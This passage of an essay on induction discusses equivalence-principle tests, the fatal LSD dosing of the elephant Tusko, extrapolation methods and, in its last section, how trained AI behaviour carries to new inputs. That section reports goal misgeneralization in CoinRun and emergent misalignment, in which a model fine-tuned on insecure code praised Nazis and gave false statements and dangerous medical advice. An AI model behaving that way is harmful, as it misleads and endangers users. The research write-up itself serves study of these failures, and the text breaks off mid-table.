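for each full swing, which is about 3.7 seconds for Newton's threads. If the ratio for gold were a thousandth greater than for wood, the gold would take a two-thousandth longer over each swing. After 100 swings, or about six minutes, it would be a twentieth of a swing behind, and anyone watching could see it. If Newton had dropped the two from a height of 2 metres, the same difference would have produced a gap of only 2 millimetres.

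Wood, water and wheat are the most useful materials on the list for drawing conclusions about elephants, because they rule out the hypothesis that only metals fall alike, at least to one part in a thousand. Newton had reason to take such a hypothesis seriously, since he knew that magnetic force depends on material. He noted that magnets attract some bodies more than others and most bodies not at all.

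Newton's boxes were small, but he also had evidence about large bodies. Jupiter and its moons all fall towards the sun as they go round it. Newton calculated that if a moon's acceleration towards the sun differed from Jupiter's by one part in a thousand, its orbit would be off-centre by a fifth of the distance from Jupiter to its outermost moon. Astronomers would easily have seen such an offset, but they saw none.

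Newton also compared our moon with falling stones. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as we are. If the force that holds it in orbit weakens with the square of the distance, then at the earth's surface it would make the moon fall about 15 Paris feet in the first second, just as stones do. Newton concluded that the force is ordinary gravity. Norton (2020), in *Newton on Universal Gravitation*, points out that gravity might act only on earthly matter, and some other force of the same strength only on heavenly matter. Newton ruled this out with a general rule that like effects have like causes. Norton, who holds that facts rather than rules justify inductions, replaces the rule with the claim that the moon's matter would behave like earthly matter if someone brought it here.

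### What the third rule leaves open

Newton used the third of his "rules of reasoning" to get from these bodies to all bodies. Under this rule, a quality should count as belonging to all bodies if it can't be increased or diminished and is "found to belong to all bodies within the reach of our experiments". Newton thought that this is how we know that bodies too small to see are extended and impenetrable.

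The rule does not cover the hardest step, which is generalising from a few tested materials to everything on earth. Newton had tested nine materials with pendulums, yet in applying the rule he wrote that all bodies within reach of experiment have weight in proportion to their matter. Those bodies include many he had not tested, so he had already taken this step before he used the rule to extend the claim to the rest of the universe. The rule also doesn't specify how varied the tested bodies must be, so an experimenter who had tested only metals could apply it with equal confidence.

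Newton had another argument, which relied less on the rule. He thought, as he said Aristotle and Descartes had, that bodies differ only in the form of their matter, so one kind could gradually turn into another. If some kind of body had less weight for its quantity of matter than others, a body could then gain or lose weight just by changing its form, which he took his experiments to rule out. The argument also applies to elephants, although Newton did not mention them. An elephant builds its body out of plants and water, so if its flesh fell differently from them, matter would have to start falling differently when the elephant digested it.

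Newton's fourth rule adds that people should hold to such a generalisation until new observations correct it, even if they can imagine contrary hypotheses. Merely inventing a predicate such as "splitwise" therefore gives physicists no reason to change their minds. But Smith notes in *Closing the Loop* that Newton considered his theory of gravity provisional, partly because he had reached it by induction.

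### Eötvös and the twisted fibre

In the first decade of the twentieth century, the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and two colleagues, Pekár and Fekete, compared materials using a torsion balance, which required no timing. The balance was a light horizontal bar that hung from a thin fibre and carried a different material at each end.

Gravity pulls each end of the bar towards the earth in proportion to its gravitational mass, and the earth's rotation tends to throw it outwards in proportion to its inertial mass. Except at the poles and the equator, the outward effect has a horizontal part, which in Budapest is about a six-hundredth of g. If the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass differed between the two materials, the horizontal forces on the ends would not balance and the bar would twist the fibre. Turning the whole apparatus round would reverse this twist, so the experimenters could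 distinguish it from any twist already in the fibre.

They found no clear difference between the materials they tested, which included copper, platinum, water, snakewood and tallow (animal fat). *MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) gives their precision as five parts in a billion. That is about 200,000 times better than Newton's. Their results appeared in 1922, three years after Eötvös's death.

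### A rival with a number attached

In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and four colleagues reanalyzed these results. Each comparison alone had seemed consistent with no difference in acceleration. But when they plotted the small remaining differences against a property of the samples that Eötvös could not have known about, the points lay close to a straight line through zero.

The property was the number of baryons (protons and neutrons, in ordinary matter) per unit of mass. It varies between materials because a nucleus has slightly less mass than its protons and neutrons would have separately. The more tightly a nucleus is bound, the more mass is missing, so a kilogram of iron contains almost 1% more baryons than a kilogram of hydrogen. Fischbach and his colleagues suggested that a previously unknown force, which newspapers called the fifth force, acts on baryons. *Significance of Composition-Dependent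 Effects in Fifth-Force Searches* (2020) describes the idea in general form: each body feels an extra force in proportion to its baryon number B. A body of mass m then has the acceleration

a = g + F(B/m),

where F is the extra force on each baryon. Two materials fall differently only if their values of B/m differ.

The next table gives B/m for several materials, calculated from standard atomic masses with the hydrogen atom as the unit of mass. The last column gives electrons per unit of mass, since physicists have also looked for forces that act on electrons. The values for the animal are estimates for a body that is 65% oxygen, 18% carbon and 10% hydrogen by mass.

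| Material | Baryons per unit of mass | Electrons per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.00899 | 0.47 |
| Brass | 1.00895 | 0.46 |
| Titanium | 1.00891 | 0.46 |
| Aluminium | 1.00851 | 0.49 |
| Platinum | 1.00801 | 0.40 |
| Animal body | about 1.0073 | about 0.55 |
| Water | 1.00723 | 0.56 |
| Beryllium | 1.00646 | 0.45 |

Iron and brass would be a very poor choice for testing this hypothesis. They look and feel different, but their baryon figures are almost the same, so they would fall almost alike even if the force existed. Beryllium and titanium would be a better choice because their figures are far apart, even though both are light metals and most people would think them less varied than gold and wheat.

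The Eöt-Wash group at the University of Washington used that pair in *Test of the Equivalence Principle Using a Rotating Torsion Balance* (2007). Four beryllium bodies and four titanium ones hung from a fine tungsten wire, with each material on its own side, while a turntable slowly rotated the apparatus. If an outside object attracted one material more than the other, the wire would twist back and forth once per turn. Wagner, Schlamminger and colleagues (2012), in *Torsion-balance tests of the weak equivalence principle*, added a second pair, beryllium and aluminium, and reported precisions of about one part in 10¹³ for both. They recommend using two pairs of materials and two attracting objects, in case the quantity an unknown force acts on happens to cancel out in one of them. *A New Torsion Balance for the Search of Long-range Interactions* (2021) describes an instrument with aluminium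 and silica, which its designers chose because the two differ in both baryons and electrons per unit of mass.

None of these experiments found the force. *Resource Letter PTG-1* (2010), a guide to the literature on gravity, says that later results put strong limits on the force and interest faded. But nobody has explained the straight line. *The Eötvös Paradox* (2019) reports a consensus that the original experiment had no obvious flaw and that the 1986 analysis was correct, although no credible evidence for the force has appeared since.

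Some physicists still think the pattern means something. In 1923 the physicist Potter compared several materials with brass and found no difference for any of them. McDuffie, Fischbach and colleagues (2021), in *Indications of a Fifth Force Coupling to Baryon Number*, plotted all his results together and found signs of the same dependence on baryons. They were looking for a pattern that Fischbach had described decades earlier, so Peirce's objection to patterns found after the event is weaker here. But Potter's instrument was far less sensitive than those that have found nothing. *Some Recent Developments in 5th Force Searches* (2021) replies that a different sort of force might have affected Eötvös's balance but gone undetected by modern ones. This is possible, but Krause, Bertaux and McNamara (2022), who explore one such force in *Phenomenological Implications of a Magnetic 5th Force*, concede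 that modern experiments have not supported Eötvös's pattern.

The dispute matters for fundamental physics, but it hardly affects predictions about how an elephant falls. The differences in Eötvös's data were at most about a hundred-millionth of g. Even if those differences were real, an elephant and an iron ball dropped together in a vacuum would have fallen the same distance to within a thousandth of a millimetre after 20 metres.

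### Titanium and platinum in orbit

The most precise comparison so far comes from the French satellite MICROSCOPE, which orbited the earth from April 2016 to October 2018. It carried two hollow cylinders, a titanium alloy one and a platinum alloy one, nested one inside the other. Electric forces kept them in position as they fell around the earth. If one material had fallen faster, the instrument would have had to push harder on it to keep the two aligned. The satellite also rotated, so a real difference would have made the push vary at a known frequency.

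Physicists state such results as the Eötvös ratio η, which is the difference between two accelerations divided by their average. Touboul and colleagues reported

η = (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵

for titanium and platinum. The first error is statistical, and the second allows for faults in the apparatus, mainly those due to changes of temperature. Zero is well within the errors. The satellite also carried a second pair of cylinders, both of platinum, for which any difference would have had to come from the apparatus. Their ratio was (0.0 ± 1.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻¹⁵. The team had cut out short disturbances, probably caused by crackling in the satellite's insulation, and they checked that this would not hide a real effect by adding artificial signals to the data and recovering them.

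A newer result is less precise but covers other materials and another source of gravity. *An Improved Torsion Balance Test of the Equivalence Principle Towards the Sun* (2026) compared how beryllium and aluminium fall towards the sun, and found that any difference is below 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ with 95% confidence, a limit four times better than that of earlier tests towards the sun. Torsion balances are also still needed to detect short-range forces. The force proposed in 1986 was supposed to reach between a metre and a kilometre, so a satellite hundreds of kilometres up would not have detected it.

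### Why the conclusion covers elephants

A test with an iron ball and a brass ball is not enough to show how an elephant falls. Suppose the balls land together to within one part in a thousand. A force on baryons could be too weak to detect in that test and still make the elephant's acceleration differ from the iron ball's by about 4%, because the difference in baryons per unit of mass is about forty times as large between iron and an animal as between iron and brass. After a 20-metre fall, the elephant and the iron ball would be about 80 centimetres apart. A force on electrons could also affect the elephant more than a brass ball, because the elephant contains much more hydrogen, which has about twice as many electrons for its mass as most other elements.

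The later tests cover the elephant, although none of them used one. Beryllium and titanium differ more in baryons per unit of mass than iron and an animal do. The animal's number of electrons per unit of mass is outside the range of the metals, but the hypothesized effect is proportional to this number, so a limit for one pair of materials can be converted into a limit for another. The MICROSCOPE result implies that, if a long-range force acted on either baryons or electrons, the accelerations of iron and an elephant would differ by no more than about twice as much as those of titanium and platinum. In a 20-metre fall, the gap between them would be less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

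Other tests covered the more obvious differences. Newton's wheat and Eötvös's tallow came from living things. An elephant is much bigger than anything on a torsion balance but much smaller than the moon. According to Touboul and colleagues, 48 years of laser measurements have compared how the earth and moon fall towards the sun to within 7.1 parts in 10¹⁴. Astronauts float beside the metal walls of their spacecraft because both are falling around the earth together. If living bodies fell even a thousandth more slowly than metal, an astronaut would drift more than 40 centimetres towards a wall in ten seconds.

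The other half of the answer is accepted theory, without which a comparison of titanium with platinum would have no obvious bearing on animals. Chemists and physicists have found that animals and metals both consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, in different proportions and arrangements. Any difference in how an elephant and a metal fall could therefore depend on only a short list of quantities, and experimenters can choose materials that differ widely in each of them.

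This answer still assumes that how a body falls depends only on what it consists of and how its parts are bound together, and that large living animals have no further property that matters. Observations of floating astronauts make such a property hard to believe in, but only to the precision of those observations. The answer also assumes that the list of quantities is complete. A force might depend on a quantity that happens to be equal in every pair of materials anyone has compared but differs between iron and elephants. Physicists can make this less likely by testing more pairs, but they can't exclude it. Nobody has analysed every elephant, so the claim that elephants consist of ordinary matter is also an induction.

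The law covers all bodies, and it has much less support for some of them than for elephants. For example, none of the tests described here included antimatter, which consists of antiparticles. Wagner and colleagues point out that some possible forces would act in opposite directions on particles and antiparticles. In 2023 physicists at CERN found that antihydrogen atoms fall downwards, but they could measure the acceleration only to within about a fifth of g.

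## What can be inferred when the difference does matter?

Physicists could extend their law to elephants because none of the differences they tested had a detectable effect. But investigators often have to draw conclusions about cases that differ from the tested ones in ways they know or suspect matter. Philosophers call this extrapolation, and one of its best-known failures involved an elephant.

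In August 1962, the psychiatrists Louis Jolyon West and Chester Pierce and the zoo director Warren Thomas injected Tusko, a male Asian elephant in Oklahoma City, with 297 milligrams of LSD. They wanted to know whether the drug would bring on musth, which their paper, *Lysergic acid diethylamide* (1962), described as a form of madness that affects adult males once or twice a year. Tusko collapsed in convulsions five minutes after the injection and died an hour and thirty-five minutes later.

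The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Cats and monkeys need at least ten times as much LSD for their weight as people do, according to Whitfield's *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006). The three men expected elephants to be resistant too, so they thought the dose was cautious. Siegel (1984) gives Tusko's weight as between 2,954 and 3,182 kg, which fits that dose. Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered LSD, later put the weight at 5,000 kg, which would make the dose only 0.06 mg per kilogram. *Hofmann vs. Paracelsus* (Henríquez-Hernández, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues, 2023), a review of psychedelic overdoses, gives this lower figure.

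The LSD may not have killed Tusko. Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* (2002) recounts that the experimenters tried to stop his convulsions with 2,800 mg of promazine, a sedating antipsychotic, and later injected an unstated amount of the barbiturate pentobarbital. Critics have suggested that these drugs caused his death. Siegel later gave two other elephants up to 0.1 mg of LSD per kilogram, and both survived. But they drank it in water, while Tusko was injected, so their survival doesn't show that his dose was safe.

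### Which difference between a cat and an elephant?

Many accounts blame the death on a scaling mistake. The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *How much LSD should you give an elephant?* (2020), reconstructed the dose from a 2.6 kg cat given 0.1 mg per kilogram, or 0.26 mg in all. A 2,970 kg elephant weighs 1,142 times as much, so its dose comes to 297 mg. He objected to scaling by weight because large animals have slower metabolisms per kilogram, so they probably break down and excrete drugs more slowly.

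Biologists commonly estimate that an animal's metabolic rate is proportional to its weight to the 3/4 power. Scaling the cat's dose this way gives 1,142^(3/4) × 0.26 mg, or about 51 mg. Scaling by surface area, which grows roughly as the 2/3 power of weight, gives 28 mg. One can also start from a 70 kg person, for whom 0.2 mg is enough to cause severe symptoms.

| Dose proportional to | Scaled from the cat | Scaled from a person |
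|---|---|---|
| weight | 297 mg | 8.5 mg |
| weight to the power 3/4 | 51 mg | 3.3 mg |
| weight to the power 2/3 | 28 mg | 2.4 mg |

The choice of starting animal matters more than the choice of power. Correcting the cat's dose for metabolism would still have given Tusko fifteen times as much as making the same correction to a human dose. Schmidt-Nielsen also tried scaling the human dose by the weight of the brain, where LSD has its main effects, and got only 0.4 mg.

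Each way of scaling a dose assumes that a particular difference between the animals matters. A drug's concentration soon after an injection is roughly D/V, where D is the dose and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The total exposure, or the concentration added up over time, is D/CL, where CL is the clearance, the volume of blood cleared of the drug each minute. Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, report that V grows roughly in proportion to weight and CL roughly as its 3/4 power. The dose should therefore scale with weight to give an elephant and a cat the same initial concentration, but with the 3/4 power of weight to give them the same total exposure.

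The time a body takes to remove half of a drug is proportional to V/CL, and so to the 1/4 power of weight. By this estimate, LSD would stay in an elephant nearly six times as long as in a cat. But Tusko collapsed within five minutes, and LSD affects people for hours, so neither an elephant nor a cat would have removed much of it by then. His slow metabolism therefore seems a poor explanation of his collapse, though it may help explain why he did not recover.

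Even when metabolism matters, the power is uncertain. Mallillin and colleagues call 0.75 a convenient default and report that estimates for particular processes mostly fall between 0.67 and 0.80. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* cites a review that found values from 0.42 to 0.97. Scaled from the same cat, the dose would be 5 mg at the lowest value and 240 mg at the highest. For some substances, metabolism doesn't matter at all. *An interdisciplinary framework for derivation of occupational exposure limits* considers metabolic scaling inappropriate for a chemical that corrodes skin on contact, for example.

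Species also differ in ways that have little to do with size. According to Henríquez-Hernández and colleagues, the dose of injected LSD that kills half the animals is 50 to 60 mg per kilogram in mice, 16.5 in rats and 0.3 in rabbits. If a mouse weighs 25 g, a rat 250 g and a rabbit 2.5 kg, then under the 3/4 power rule the dose per kilogram should fall by a factor of 1.8 at each step. Starting from 55 mg per kilogram in mice, the rule gives 31 in rats, which is within a factor of two of the measured dose, but 17 in rabbits, which is nearly sixty times too high.

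Drug developers can try to estimate how a drug's clearance varies with body weight by testing several species. In an invented example, Mallillin and colleagues measure clearance in four species and fit a line to the logarithms of clearance and weight. The line accounts for 94% of the variation and predicts a human clearance of 110 millilitres a minute. But people weigh far more than any of the four species, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 6 to 1,970 millilitres a minute. A close fit among the tested animals is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one. Mallillin and colleagues recommend treating scaling by weight as a starting hypothesis and checking it against measurements of how each species' enzymes and tissues handle the drug.

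### The extrapolator's circle

West and his colleagues needed to know whether elephants react to LSD more like cats or more like people. They could find out by giving LSD to an elephant, but they had looked at other species in order to predict the result of doing so. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To use a model, such as a laboratory animal, an investigator must know that it resembles the target in the relevant respects. But if she knew enough about the target to judge that, it seems she would not need the model.

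Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this difficulty to attack animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996). In their view, a researcher can infer how a person will react from how a rat reacts only if the same causes produce the reaction in both and no other difference between them would affect it. They thought evolution gives a general reason to expect such differences, because species have adapted to different ways of life and can perform the same function, such as removing a poison, by different means. Dogs, for example, lack an enzyme that people use to break down certain drugs.

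LaFollette and Shanks concluded that animal experiments are useful for suggesting hypotheses about people but cannot establish them. A researcher who finds that a chemical causes cancer in rats has a reason to investigate whether it does so in people, but on their view she has little more than that until someone studies people.

Their condition that there be no relevant differences seems too strict, because how similar the cases must be depends on how much the researcher wants to conclude. If rats absorb twice as much of a poison as people do, she can't assume that the same dose will cause as many cancers in people, but she may still be right that it will cause some. Steel makes this point, and thinks that many useful extrapolations are this modest. But even to infer only that a chemical is harmful to people, she needs a reason to think that they have no defence against it that rats lack.

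### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel answers the circle by arguing that an investigator can learn enough about the target to choose a model without first learning the effect she wants to predict. In his method, comparative process tracing, she works out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the model, and then compares the model with the target at the steps where they are most likely to differ.

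His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. If researchers had only these results, they would not know which animal to use as a model for people. General resemblance would not help, since rats and mice are much more like each other than either is like a person. The difference in size between rats and mice would not help either, because under the 3/4 power rule it would change the harmful dose per kilogram by less than a factor of two.

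Researchers found that the difference comes from enzymes in the liver. Some convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound, which can bind to DNA and cause mutations that lead to cancer. Others neutralise the compound before it reaches the DNA. Mice have a very effective form of these protective enzymes, but rats do not. Experiments on human liver tissue showed that people also neutralise the compound poorly, so rats are the better model for humans in this respect.

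Researchers had to study the target to get this evidence, but a sample of human liver was enough for the comparison that mattered, without feeding aflatoxin to volunteers and waiting for tumours.

An investigator comparing rats with people need not measure every step by which aflatoxin causes cancer. People might differ from rats in how much aflatoxin they absorb, how fast they convert it and how well they neutralise it. If aflatoxin causes cancer only by binding to DNA, these differences can affect the risk only by changing how much of it binds, so she can measure the bound aflatoxin instead. This measurement wouldn't capture later differences, such as in how well cells repair their DNA, and it wouldn't be enough if aflatoxin also caused cancer in some other way.

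Process tracing is only as reliable as the investigator's knowledge of the process. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, in *Problems with Using Mechanisms to Solve the Problem of Extrapolation* (2013), argue that this knowledge is often too incomplete. For example, in the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to patients who had survived a heart attack, because extra heartbeats often precede sudden death in such patients and the drugs suppress them. A large randomised trial then found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. The doctors were right that the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

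The investigator also has to judge which steps are likely to differ between species, and she has to learn this from earlier comparisons of other chemicals and animals. So Steel replaces the circle with a series of earlier inductions, much as Norton traces the support for one fact about chemistry to other facts. This seems to me an improvement, because toxicologists have compared many species' livers and know that protective enzymes often differ between species. When they begin work on a new poison, they already have some idea which differences to look for.

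### Reweighting a result for a new population

If investigators know which difference matters and have measured its effect among the tested cases, they may be able to calculate a result for the target population. In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible. They call a causal effect transportable if investigators can calculate it for the target population from experiments on the tested population and observations of the target.

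Suppose a new drug makes 10% of young patients and 30% of old patients dizzy in a trial. The trial took place in a town where 80% of patients are young, and a doctor wants to know what share of patients would become dizzy in a town where only 20% are young.

Pearl and Bareinboim would have her begin with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. She then adds a marker, S, pointing to anything that may differ between the towns for reasons outside the rest of the diagram:

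drug → dizziness ← age ← S

The marker points to age because the towns have different proportions of young and old people. No marker points to dizziness, which means patients of the same age are assumed to react to the drug the same way in both towns.

Let x be taking the drug, y becoming dizzy and z a patient's age group. The notation do(x) means that somebody gives the drug to patients, as in a trial, rather than merely observing who takes it. P stands for probabilities in the trial town and P* for those in the other town. The doctor wants P*(y | do(x)), which she can split by age:

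P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)),

where the sum is over the age groups. Taking a drug does not change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is simply P*(z), the proportion of the town's patients in each group. Because no marker points to dizziness, she can also replace P*(y | do(x), z) with the figure from the trial. This gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

| Town | Young | Old | Probability of dizziness |
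|---|---|---|---|
| Trial town | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 |
| Other town | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26 |

The drug would make 26% of the other town's patients dizzy, nearly twice the proportion in the trial. In machine learning, a change like this between training and use is a form of distribution shift. To predict this, the doctor needs the results for each age group and a count of the new town's patients, but she doesn't need to give anyone there the drug.

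She can go wrong by reweighting for the wrong characteristic. Suppose the trial had recorded hair colour instead of age, and that all the old patients in the trial town had grey hair and none of the young ones did. The trial would then show dizziness in 30% of grey-haired patients and 10% of the rest. Reweighting for a third town, where only 5% of patients have grey hair, gives 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.11.

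The figure of 0.11 is correct if the third town has a smaller proportion of old people than the trial town. But if the proportion is the same and most of the old people dye their hair, the correct figure is still 0.14. Hair colour is statistically relevant to dizziness in the trial, in Salmon's sense, but dyeing someone's hair does not change her risk of dizziness. The trial results and the number of people with grey hair are the same either way, so the doctor can't choose between 0.11 and 0.14 without knowing why the towns differ in hair colour. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill to make the same point. It may differ between two cities because their residents differ in age, or only because they differ in education.

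### When no formula exists

In other cases the answer can't be calculated from the available data. Suppose old people in the second town often take another medicine that might change how the drug affects them, and nobody has tested the combination. The diagram now needs a marker pointing directly to dizziness. The drug might make 30% of the old people there dizzy, as in the trial, or 60%. Both possibilities fit the trial results and the age count, but the first gives 0.26 for the whole town and the second gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. No formula that uses only those data can be right in both cases.

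More generally, an effect is not transportable if two causal models fit the same diagram and all the available kinds of data but disagree about the effect in the target. In *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012), Bareinboim and Pearl gave a procedure that uses the diagram to find a formula for that effect whenever one exists. If the procedure fails, investigators need more data or stronger assumptions. The doctor might learn enough by observing patients in the second town who already take the drug, provided she could allow for whatever led them to take it, but then she could work out the effect there without the trial.

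Even with the right formula, she needs trial results for every group that occurs in the target. If the trial had included nobody over 80, she could not learn anything about patients over 80 by reweighting. Likewise, Tusko's experimenters could not have reweighted results from cats to suit an elephant, because no cat weighs 3 tonnes. They would have had to extend a curve far beyond the tested weights, or compare the animals' reactions to LSD step by step.

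A more general objection is that drawing the diagram requires the doctor to assume much of what she wanted to find out. By leaving out a marker on dizziness, she assumes that age accounts for every relevant difference between the towns. Donal Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of Causal Effects*, raises a related objection to econometric methods of extrapolation. He argues that they can require so much knowledge of the target that an investigator who had it could work out the effect there without the experiment, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

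The objection is right that Pearl and Bareinboim's method can't supply the diagram. But the doctor can know that patients of the same age react alike without knowing how they react, just as a chemist can know that all samples of an element have the same melting point without knowing what it is. The doctor might have evidence of this from earlier trials of similar drugs in several towns, if patients of the same age had similar rates of dizziness in every town. She would still need the new trial to find the rates of 10% and 30%. The earlier trials would make the assumption reasonable for another ordinary town, but they would be much weaker evidence for a town where many people took an untested medicine.

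When investigators have no such evidence, they can sometimes test the target itself at little risk. Illinois Science Council's *LSD and the Elephant* points out that researchers who try a drug in a new species now start with a low dose and increase it gradually. The lowest dose in Siegel's experiment was 0.003 mg per kilogram, or about 9 mg for an elephant of Tusko's weight. If West and his colleagues had started with that dose, they would have learned something about how elephants react to LSD before deciding whether to give Tusko thirty times as much.

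## How far does behaviour trained into an AI system carry to new inputs?

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, but users will later give those systems inputs that nobody tested. Two inductions can then fail. The system applies a rule that fit its training examples to inputs unlike them, and the developers infer from a limited number of tests how it will behave in use.

### Why the examples do not settle the rule

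Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. During training, a computer changes the parameters step by step until the outputs for a set of examples are close to the ones the developers want. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and many other rules would have fitted the same examples.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a person or program has tried six kinds, found them all nasty, and must guess whether the other two, A and B, are nasty too. There are four possibilities for A and B, and all four fit the six results. The table gives the number of wrong guesses in each case.

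| Learner's guess | Both nasty | Only B tasty | Only A tasty | Both tasty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B tasty | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside their training data, even those that predict the opposite of any pattern in the data. If there are two possible labels, each algorithm is wrong half the time on average. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue" raises the same problem: the examples fit many rules, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the examples.

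The theorems are less damaging than they sound, because counting every labelling equally assumes that learning is impossible. If bowl A is as likely to be tasty as nasty whatever the other bowls were like, then tasting the others provides no evidence about A, just as nine heads provide no evidence about the tenth toss of a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to make this assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies ever recommending it and describes it as a mathematical tool.

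Wolpert adds, however, that it is not enough to reply that real problems are not like that, because anyone who prefers one algorithm to another has to assume that it suits the problems it will meet. For example, scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and pick the algorithm that predicts that part best. Always picking the worst algorithm would do equally well on average over all possible problems. Nearly everyone prefers to pick the best, and Wolpert thinks this preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

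Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a weaker conclusion, which does not require counting all labellings equally. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit the data just as well. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that anyone has to justify a bias for all problems at once. Besides data, many standard algorithms need a set of candidate rules, which the user chooses for the problem at hand, and they provably do well relative to that set. This is close to Norton's view that all induction is local, and to Mackie's account, on which Mill's methods work only if the cause is on the investigator's list.

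A large neural network has an enormous number of candidate rules, so its behaviour on new inputs depends greatly on which of them training favours. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that networks favour simple rules and that this preference suits the real world. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. Of all sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. The labels in real data sets can often be compressed much further.

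Goldblum and colleagues also found a preference for simplicity that nobody had designed. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks built to recognise photographs. These networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Untrained language models, with random parameters, gave higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones.

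This helps to explain why learning from examples works. But training may not produce the rule the developers had in mind, because several simple rules may fit the examples. If every swan in a set of training photographs is white and has a long neck, "white" is about as simple a rule as "long-necked". Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems from cases where a network receives inputs of a different kind from its training data.

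### What a change of inputs can cost

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a rule can do when the inputs change. They call the original kind of input the source and the new kind the target. For any rule h in the set H that a learner can choose from,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ,

where ε_S(h) is the rule's rate of error on the source and ε_T(h) its rate of error on the target.

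The term d measures how much the source and target differ, as far as the rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules. The term λ is the lowest total error on source and target that any single rule in H achieves.

Suppose a program sorts photographs of water birds into swans and other birds, and can use only two rules. It can call a bird a swan if it is white, or if it has a long neck. The figures below are invented.

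| Photographs | Error of "white" | Error of "long neck" | The two rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| European (source) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Australian (target) | 39% | 1% | 40% |

Here d is 40% − 2% = 38%. The best shared rule is "long neck", so λ is 1% + 1% = 2%. For "white", the bound on the Australian error is 1% + 38% + 2% = 41%, close to the true error of 39%. The bound for "long neck" is also 41%, although its true error is only 1%. The bounds are equal because the two rules had the same error in Europe and the other two terms are the same for every rule. The bound therefore limits the error in Australia without identifying which rule will carry over.

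Developers can measure the error on the source from labelled examples. They can also estimate d from unlabelled Australian photographs, because they only need to see where the rules disagree. But to find λ, they would need correct labels for the Australian birds, which the program was meant to supply. This is the extrapolator's circle again. If they assume that λ is small, they are assuming that some rule available to the program works on both continents.

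The bound is also uninformative if H is rich enough. A large network can represent two rules that agree on every source input and disagree on nearly every target input. This makes d close to 100%, so the bound allows any error.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The layout varied between training levels, but the coin was always at the far end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" both fitted the training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

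"Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished them, just as testing more brass balls could not distinguish a law about metals from a law about all bodies. The researchers would have had to move the coin during training. They could see this easily because the game is simple and they had fixed the coin's position on purpose. Today's language models learn from far more varied examples, but nobody can list everything that stays constant across them.

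### From insecure code to unrelated questions

A language model is a neural network that produces text. After its main training, developers often fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that had security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

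*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, made false statements of fact and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning examples. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow task to unrelated questions.

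They used two other sets of examples as controls.

| Request in the examples | Answer in the examples | Harmful answers to unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary programming task | flawed code, without warning | yes |
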